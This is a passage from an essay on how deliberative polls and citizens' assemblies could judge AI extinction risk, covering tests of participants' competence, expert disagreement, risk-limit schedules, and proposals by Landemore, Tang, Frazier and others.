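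No deliberative poll appears to have done this on AI catastrophe. The closest example is an experiment by Hewitt and colleagues that used six chatbots in place of the panels. The chatbots' effects on opinion differed significantly on only one of 12 topics, US emissions targets (*p* = 0.01), and that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. But companies train their models on overlapping material. Flechtner reports that groups of models show about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies, so six chatbots may be closer to one panel than to six.

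Revel and Pénigaud argue that no collective will exists apart from the procedure used to find it. If so, different panels might reasonably give different results on questions about what people want. But a probability of extinction is a judgement about the world, so a panel's estimate shouldn't depend on which people were available to attend.

The test works when experts disagree, and it is probably the best single check on a briefing. But a briefing can pass and still be inaccurate, since every panel could share the same mistake.

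### Forecasts that resolve soon

Organisers can compare some of the participants' beliefs with what later happens. They could ask, before and after the briefing, how likely it is that an AI system will reach a certain score on a test within a year, or that a government will pass a particular law. Accuracy is usually measured with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When a participant raises her forecast from 50% to 70%, her score improves from 0.25 to 0.09 if the event happens and worsens from 0.25 to 0.49 if it doesn't.

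One question shows very little, because good forecasts often miss. Suppose the true chance of each event is 70%, and the briefing moves everyone from 50% to exactly 70%. The average improvement would be 0.04 per question, but luck would make the improvement on any one question vary with a standard deviation of 0.18. For the average to be statistically significant, the poll would need

(1.96 × 0.18 / 0.04)² ≈ 80 independent questions

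Eighty questions are probably too many for one participant. Organisers could give each person ten, so that the sample covered all 80. But it would be hard to find 80 independent questions about AI, since one unexpected breakthrough could determine the answers to many of them.

Short-run forecasts can be scored even when experts disagree, because events settle each question. But skill at short-run forecasting may not carry over to forecasting catastrophe, and in the 2022 tournament short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with long-term worry. The test is therefore better at detecting a bad briefing than at confirming a good one. If participants forecast the next year less accurately than the control group, there is little reason to prefer their views about 2100.

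### Whether a large group cancels its members' errors

Even if individual participants judge the risk badly, the group might do better. The classic argument for this is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a yes-or-no question has a right answer and that each voter has the same chance of getting it right, independently of the others. If that chance is above 50%, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. In a group of 201, the majority is right about 92% of the time if each voter is right 55% of the time, but only about 8% of the time if each is right 45% of the time. For a question such as whether today's safety methods would control a far more capable AI, nobody knows whether a member of the public has a better or worse than 50% chance of being right.

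The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues for large groups because they are more diverse, and people with different backgrounds notice different parts of a problem. Her argument is plausible for some of the premises about AI. A nurse, a soldier and a local councillor have each seen how institutions behave in an emergency, which bears on how well society would respond to a dangerous system. Their experience is much less relevant to whether training will give AI systems dangerous goals.

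Both arguments weaken when people share errors. Suppose *n* people each estimate a quantity, their errors have variance *s*², and the errors of any two people correlate at *r*. The variance of the group's average error is then

*s*² × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

Only the second term shrinks as the group grows. Dividing *s*² by this variance gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable.

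| Correlation between errors | 200 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Two hundred people whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3 provide about as much information as 3.3 independent judges, and recruiting another 1,800 adds almost nothing. A shared briefing can easily create such a correlation, and so can the news people read before they arrive.

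Using several panels would help here as well. If 200 people are split between ten panels, and their errors correlate at 0.3 within each panel's audience but not between audiences, they are equivalent to about 30 independent judges. But the panels come from the same field and know the same literature, so errors may also correlate between audiences. A correlation of 0.1 between audiences would reduce the figure to about eight.

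Organisers of an AI poll could also offer "I can't judge this" as an answer. In the voting model of *Aggregating Information by Voting*, the least-informed citizens sensibly abstain even though everybody wants the right outcome, and turnout in a large electorate approaches 50 to 60%. However, the people who choose "I can't judge this" might be modest rather than ignorant, and the remaining respondents would no longer represent the public. Pollsters should publish the result both with and without the people who chose that answer.

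### What lay people could be competent to judge

These tests reflect a disagreement about whether lay people can have an informed opinion on a technical dispute at all. Sceptics think that most people reason badly about politics, follow their group and look for support for what they already believe. Niemeyer and colleagues quote a later book by Bartels and Christopher Achen, which holds that people "cannot engage in much thoughtful political deliberation, nor should they". The sceptics' case looks even stronger for AI. If researchers who have spent years on the subject can't settle it, a lay person won't be able to after a weekend. Lay people are also in the position of Goldman's novice, who has few good ways to tell which expert to trust.

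Niemeyer and colleagues reply that most evidence of incompetence comes from people reasoning alone. They draw on the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that reasoning evolved for persuading others and assessing their arguments, so it works best in groups. The improvements in their 19 forums support this, but only for consistency. Discussion also can't supply evidence that the experts lack.

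A better defence is that informed participants must understand what the experts disagree about and be as uncertain as the evidence warrants, but needn't work out who is right. We don't usually call a judge uninformed for finding that the evidence leaves a question open. A participant who says "somewhere between 1% and 40%, and it depends mostly on whether AI systems develop goals of their own" may have understood the dispute better than one who says 10% and can't explain why.

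The two sides would count different results as success.

| Test | If "informed" means judging the risk correctly | If "informed" means understanding the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz | Participants know the facts that bear on the risk | Each camp accepts participants' summaries of its case |
| Consistency | Their estimates follow from premises that are true | Their estimates follow from their own premises, and they can say which premise matters most |
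| Change of panel | Estimates barely move | Participants' ranges are wide enough to include the averages from other panels |
| Short-run forecasts | They are more accurate than the control group | Events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time |

Organisers can't fully apply the stricter standard, because nobody yet knows which premises are true. They can apply nearly all of the looser standard within a year, and a poll could clearly fail it. For example, if participants left the briefing with narrow ranges, and people briefed by a second panel gave an average far outside those ranges, the first briefing would have made people overconfident, whatever the true risk is.

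To measure participants' uncertainty, the questionnaire would have to ask for a range as well as a single figure. Organisers could, for example, give each participant 20 counters to distribute among ranges such as "under 0.1%", "0.1% to 1%" and "1% to 10%". To catch participants who only repeat the experts' range, organisers could also ask what evidence would make them raise or lower their estimates, and by how much.

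The more modest standard also makes the result less useful. A group that understood the dispute perfectly might give ranges almost as wide as the experts'. The public's opinion would then be informed, but a minister deciding whether to license AI development would learn little about the size of the risk beyond what she already knew from a survey of experts.

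## Asking citizens for risk limits instead of probabilities

A minister deciding whether to license AI development could ask citizens for a *risk limit*, the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept in return for stated benefits. The minister could also ask what the government should do if the risk is higher than that. Citizens would not have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, because experts would supply a range of probabilities.

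In 2012, the political philosopher Thomas Christiano defended a similar division of labour, in which citizens choose society's aims, including how to trade them off, and experts work out how to achieve them. A blog post, *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, applies similar reasoning to AI. It calls assemblies "exceptionally well suited" to deciding how much risk a society should bear, because this requires slow thought about collective purposes and usually no technical diagnosis. Specialists would investigate incidents, because that work must be done quickly and may involve information too sensitive to share. An assembly would decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, and could later review whether they had stayed within those limits.

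Participants who set a limit wouldn't have to work out whether Yampolskiy or LeCun is right, and experts have no special authority over how much danger other people should accept. Company executives currently decide this for everyone else. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned probabilities of catastrophe of about 10–25% in interviews while their companies kept developing AI.

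### When the experts' dispute matters

Take the earlier rule for someone who weighs expected losses, with *p* as the probability of catastrophe, *L* as its cost and *C* as the cost of a policy. If the policy removes a fraction *f* of the risk, it is worth adopting when

*p* > *C* / (*f* × *L*)

If the policy costs 1 unit and halves the risk, and a catastrophe would cost 100 units, the threshold is 1 / (0.5 × 100), or 2%. The table compares this and three other thresholds with the 2022 tournament's median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI, 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from domain experts.

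| Share of risk removed | Cost of catastrophe | Threshold | Adopt if the risk is 0.38%? | Adopt if the risk is 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 2% | No | Yes |
| 50% | 1,000 | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 100 | 10% | No | No |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1% | No | Yes |

The dispute between the superforecasters and the experts affects a participant's decision only if their threshold falls between the two estimates, 0.38% and 3%. An organiser could therefore use participants' thresholds, but not their median probability estimate, to find out whether a government needs to wait for the two groups to agree. If 60% of participants had thresholds below 0.38%, a majority would favour the policy whichever group was right. But if 40% had thresholds below 0.38%, 35% between the two estimates and 25% above 3%, support would be 40% if the superforecasters were right and 75% if the experts were.

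However, the threshold depends on *f* as well as on values, and experts will dispute that forecast too. Organisers could avoid the problem by asking citizens how much cost they would accept for each percentage point of risk removed. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would cost 100 units should accept a cost of up to 1 unit per point. If a policy costs 1 unit and halves the risk, they should support it when the risk is 3%, because it removes 1.5 points, but not when the risk is 0.38%, because it removes only 0.19 points.

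### What the formula leaves out

People who agree that extinction would be terrible can still disagree enormously about *L*. Someone who counts only people alive today might set it at eight billion lives. Someone who also counts future generations might set it thousands of times higher, making the threshold so low that almost any estimate would exceed it. If an organiser told participants what *L* was, the organiser would be making that value judgement for them.

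The formula also needs to include the benefits that people would give up. *The Economics of p(doom)* asks what probability of extinction a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth. In a simple version of the problem, *V* is the value of humanity's future without advanced AI and *G* is what AI would add if all went well. Accepting a risk *r* is worthwhile if (1 − *r*)(*V* + *G*) is greater than *V*, so

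highest acceptable risk = *G* / (*V* + *G*)

The risk limit is about 9% if AI would make the future 10% better, and about 1% if it would make the future 1% better. People in poor countries may reasonably expect more from faster growth than people in rich ones, so the two groups could have different limits even if they agreed about the danger.

Delay can lead to deaths as well as economic losses. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in six million additional deaths, equal to the expected deaths from a 0.075% chance of extinction. A delay that halved the risk would therefore save lives on balance if the risk was above 0.15%. If AI would prevent 20% of deaths, the threshold would be 3%. Both thresholds ignore future generations and assume that the benefits arrive on time if nobody intervenes. Delay could also allow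 a less careful developer to catch up, or give researchers time to make AI safer. The formula can include these effects only through *f*, and experts would again have to guess its value.

Some people refuse to trade lives for benefits, however large. A questionnaire should let them say that no probability of extinction is acceptable, instead of recording their answer as the lowest number on the scale. But a limit of zero is hard to apply consistently, because giving up AI might leave humanity more exposed to other dangers, such as a pandemic.

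### Turning a limit into a rule

Citizens could also decide what should happen at each level of risk. An assembly might produce a schedule like this one:

| Chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 | Government's response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Require companies to report accidents |
| 0.1% to 1% | License the most powerful systems |
| 1% to 10% | Pause development of more powerful systems |
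| Above 10% | Shut down the most powerful existing systems too |

The government would license AI under the superforecasters' estimate but pause development under the experts' estimate, so the schedule needs a rule for disagreement. The government could act when the median expert's estimate passes the limit or, more cautiously, when a quarter of experts' estimates do. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had a median of 10%, and a quarter gave 25% or more, so a limit of 15% would trigger action only under the more cautious rule. (Their question also covered permanent disempowerment and had no deadline.) The choice between the rules depends largely on whether restricting AI needlessly would be worse than allowing a catastrophe, so citizens are as entitled as experts to make it.

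*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns against applying such a schedule mechanically, because AI risks are extremely hard to estimate and a threshold could encourage people to produce artificially low estimates. If the law allowed a risk of 1%, a company would have an incentive to estimate its system's risk at 0.9%. The paper recommends that regulators use risk limits to help set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a company must take further precautions. It is much easier to test whether an AI system can break into a computer network than to estimate the probability of extinction. A public that accepted very little risk would then want the precautions to start at a lower level of ability.

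Many specialists also think companies shouldn't set the limits themselves. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds. Almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a system crossed one. But *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which reports the views of 166 experts and a public consultation, says it "remains unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate".

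### Whether facts and values can be separated

Critics of the division of labour object that experts' estimates already contain value judgements. In the classic 1953 argument, the philosopher Richard Rudner said that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. The usual reply is that scientists can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. That works less well for AI catastrophe, where an expert has to choose which analogies to take seriously and how much benefit of the doubt to give a theoretical argument. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls risk estimates subjective and says they often depend on the stakeholder and on cultural ideas of risk.

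Values also affect the definition of a catastrophe. People who work on existential risk disagree about what counts as disempowerment, and others might consider the loss of democratic control catastrophic even if AI systems treated everyone well. Citizens ought to settle the definition before experts estimate the probability, but in most briefings the estimates come first.

Citizens also have to rely on factual beliefs to set a risk limit. Someone who thinks AI will cure cancer within ten years will accept more danger than someone who expects only slightly better chatbots, mostly because they disagree about what the technology will do. A briefing for a poll on risk limits would therefore need opposing experts on the benefits of AI as well as its dangers.

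The distinction is still useful if organisers treat it as a matter of degree. Citizens have better standing than AI researchers to say what counts as a catastrophe and how much they would give up to avoid one, even if they need researchers' help to answer. But settling these questions would not resolve most of the experts' dispute, because, as Koçak and colleagues found, little of it is about values.

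### Do people answer conditional questions consistently?

Organisers can ask about risk limits with *conditional questions*, where they fix the probability and ask what a person would want. One example is "If the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were 1%, would you support a ten-year pause?" They could repeat the question at 10%, 0.1% and 0.01% to find the level at which each person's answer changes.

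Surveys usually ask about risk and policy separately. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), for example, asks respondents how likely AI is to lead to human extinction in the next decade or two. It later asks whether society should accelerate AI progress, maintain its current rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. A respondent who says 5% and wants to slow down hasn't revealed what she would want at 1%. The probability slider also moves in steps of one percentage point, so a person who thinks the risk is 0.38% has to round it to 0% or 1%.

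Evidence from other subjects suggests people respond too little to the size of a risk. In 1999 James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys that asked what people would pay to reduce risks to their health, and found that the amounts generally rose much less than in proportion to the reduction. People who would pay $50 to remove a small risk might pay only $60 to remove one ten times larger. Setting limits for AI is unlikely to be easier, because people whose estimates can fall from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the answer format changes will struggle to set a meaningful limit between those two figures.

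Organisers can check for this in several ways:

- They can show each probability to a different random group. If 72% support a pause at 10% and 70% support it at 0.01%, respondents are probably ignoring the number. Asking one person about every level is a weaker test, because anyone can see that support ought to fall as the risk does.
- They can compare limits with beliefs. A participant who accepts no more than 1%, thinks the risk is 5% and opposes any restriction should explain why. She may think that restrictions wouldn't work.
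- They can repeat the questions after the briefing. If participants' limits rise from 1% to 5% after experts tell them that the risk is 5%, they may simply be choosing limits that allow AI to continue.

A participant may also reject the premise. Someone convinced that the risk is 40% might answer a question about 1% with 40% still in mind. Moderators could help by explaining that the question is hypothetical and that answering it doesn't concede anything about the real risk.

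An Australian survey came fairly close to asking the public for a risk limit. *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (University of Queensland, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is 1 in 30 million per flight and about 150 people die each year. The university says AI experts put the risk from AI 30,000 times higher.

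In a world of eight billion people, 150 deaths a year until 2100 is roughly equivalent, in expected deaths, to a 1 in 700,000 chance of extinction. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about 2,700 times that. If the Australians meant their answer literally, AI would be far too dangerous by either side's estimate in the expert dispute.

They probably didn't all mean it literally, because the comparison with aviation didn't ask them to give anything up for that level of safety. Few people would say they want AI to be less safe than aeroplanes, but some respondents might accept more risk if meeting the standard meant giving up a new medicine. "Expect" can also mean either "demand" or "predict". The survey is better evidence for the direction of public opinion than for any particular limit. Noetel (2026), one of the researchers, reports that nine in ten respondents said safeguards such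 as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust in AI.

### Proposals for future assemblies

Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want a citizens' assembly to influence how fast companies develop AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), they note that Amodei had just called for slower progress and that Altman agreed within hours. But each company and government fears that if it slows down, a rival will race ahead. Landemore and Tang compare them to hunters who can catch a stag together but may settle for a hare if they don't trust one another.

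Cooperation matters because it can greatly lower the threshold. If one company paused alone and removed 2% of the risk, the threshold with *C* = 1 and *L* = 100 would be 50%. If all the companies paused together and halved the risk, with the same *C* and *L* for each, the threshold would be 2%. An executive who puts the risk at 25% could therefore favour a joint pause and still refuse to pause alone.

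Landemore and Tang argue that the companies need verification and a witness everyone finds credible in order to trust one another. Amodei and Altman have promised outside evaluators employee-level access to their systems. But Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators who are hired by the companies and use the companies' own risk thresholds could reassure a rival. They propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments. Evaluators could tell its members whether companies were keeping to an agreed pace, but would be less able to say what pace is safe, because the experts disagree about that. Members would therefore also need to hear from opposing panels, and could then decide how much risk a faster pace would justify.

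Landemore had published a more detailed plan the month before. An earlier article, Landemore, Sorota and Tang's *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), had proposed a global assembly, but she now feared there might not be time to start with one. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she suggests three stages:

1. Within months, AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The results would become a draft global constitution for AI.
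2. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. If time allowed, local and national assemblies would feed their conclusions into a global assembly, which could confirm, change or replace the draft.

The questions are mainly about values, as the division of labour requires, and a risk limit would fit easily under what AI should never do. The plan would preserve public disagreements by reporting each region's results separately. It has no similar procedure for expert disagreements and doesn't specify who would brief participants, so a chatbot could end up doing it by default. Landemore herself warns that AI models aren't neutral, citing an investigation by *The Economist* in which the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed.

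The Citizens' Track is a campaign to connect public deliberation with international negotiations on AI. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies explains that communities would hold their own assemblies, alongside deliberation across borders. Officials would create "docking points" at which negotiators hear and respond to the results, so participants would advise governments rather than make binding decisions. Davies wants practitioners to work together on evidence for participants, and the campaign scheduled workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The toolkit could cheaply give thousands of people the same range of expert estimates, though several versions with different experts would be safer than one.

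Connected by Data, the British organisation acting as the campaign's interim secretariat, had earlier described five templates for global deliberation on AI, including an independent global assembly and a citizens' review of the international scientific reports on AI safety. The review would suit the division of labour particularly well, because experts would set out their disagreements in a report before citizens considered what to do about them.

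In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years. The council would choose three model constitutions, documents that set out the values and rules an AI model should follow. AI companies, research organisations and any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures could propose constitutions. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three the council chose.

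Council members would get a three-month briefing before taking office, which is far more time to learn than participants in a deliberative poll have. AI experts in government and industry would compile the material, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would probably be central to checking it. Members would learn of any dispute about catastrophe through those experts, who might see little reason to include critics of the whole enterprise. The council would also decide only how models should behave and would have no say in whether companies should build more powerful ones. A member who thought the risk was already too high could pick the most cautious constitution but couldn't ask for a pause.

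### Speed, mandate and capture

All these proposals face the objection that AI develops faster than citizens can deliberate. This is a serious problem for an assembly that judges particular AI systems, since a model might be out of date by the final weekend. It matters less for risk limits, because a person who wouldn't accept a 1% chance of extinction in January will probably feel the same in June, even if new evidence has changed experts' probabilities by then. An assembly could set limits and emergency powers in advance, and officials could apply them as the estimates changed. The assembly would need to meet again if the expected benefits changed, because they also affect how much risk is worth taking. Frazier's proposal allows for this by having the government body reconvene the council if new capabilities make a constitution inadequate.

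Securing a mandate is harder. DemocracyNext likes the idea of a global citizens' assembly but points out that no public authority "with teeth" exists at that level to enforce the assembly's conclusions. It prefers local assemblies and ones that advise on EU policy. Critics also object to giving power to people nobody elected. *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's latest book in The Nation, accuses her of trying to rescue democracy "by wringing the democracy out of it".

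Landemore replies that a global constitution for AI could gain influence as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, which governments and campaigners cite even though no court can enforce it. She also points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion. The declaration is a good precedent for general principles but a poor one for a numerical limit, which does little unless somebody has the power to stop a company that exceeds it. The comparison with early constitutions is also weak, because people left out of a decision about extinction might not get a chance to correct it. A more defensible arrangement would be for an assembly to recommend a limit and an elected legislature to adopt or reject it in public. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise considers regulators the most legitimate bodies to define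 such thresholds.

Finally, companies might capture the process. Random selection makes it hard to influence members before organisers draw their names, but companies could still influence the briefing. A council that sits for two years would also give lobbyists a small and obvious target. In Landemore's plan, the companies would even run the first consultation. She suggests using several models in dialogue to record their disagreements, and having the United Nations convene the final assembly so that companies don't end up owning the process. But a record of disagreements would be of limited use if all the companies that control the models benefit from the same answer.

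If an assembly sets a risk limit of 1%, a company that can choose who estimates the risk can still get the decision it wants without influencing the citizens. The rule would have to name estimators whom the companies neither pay nor select, and require them to publish their reasoning and the full range of their estimates.
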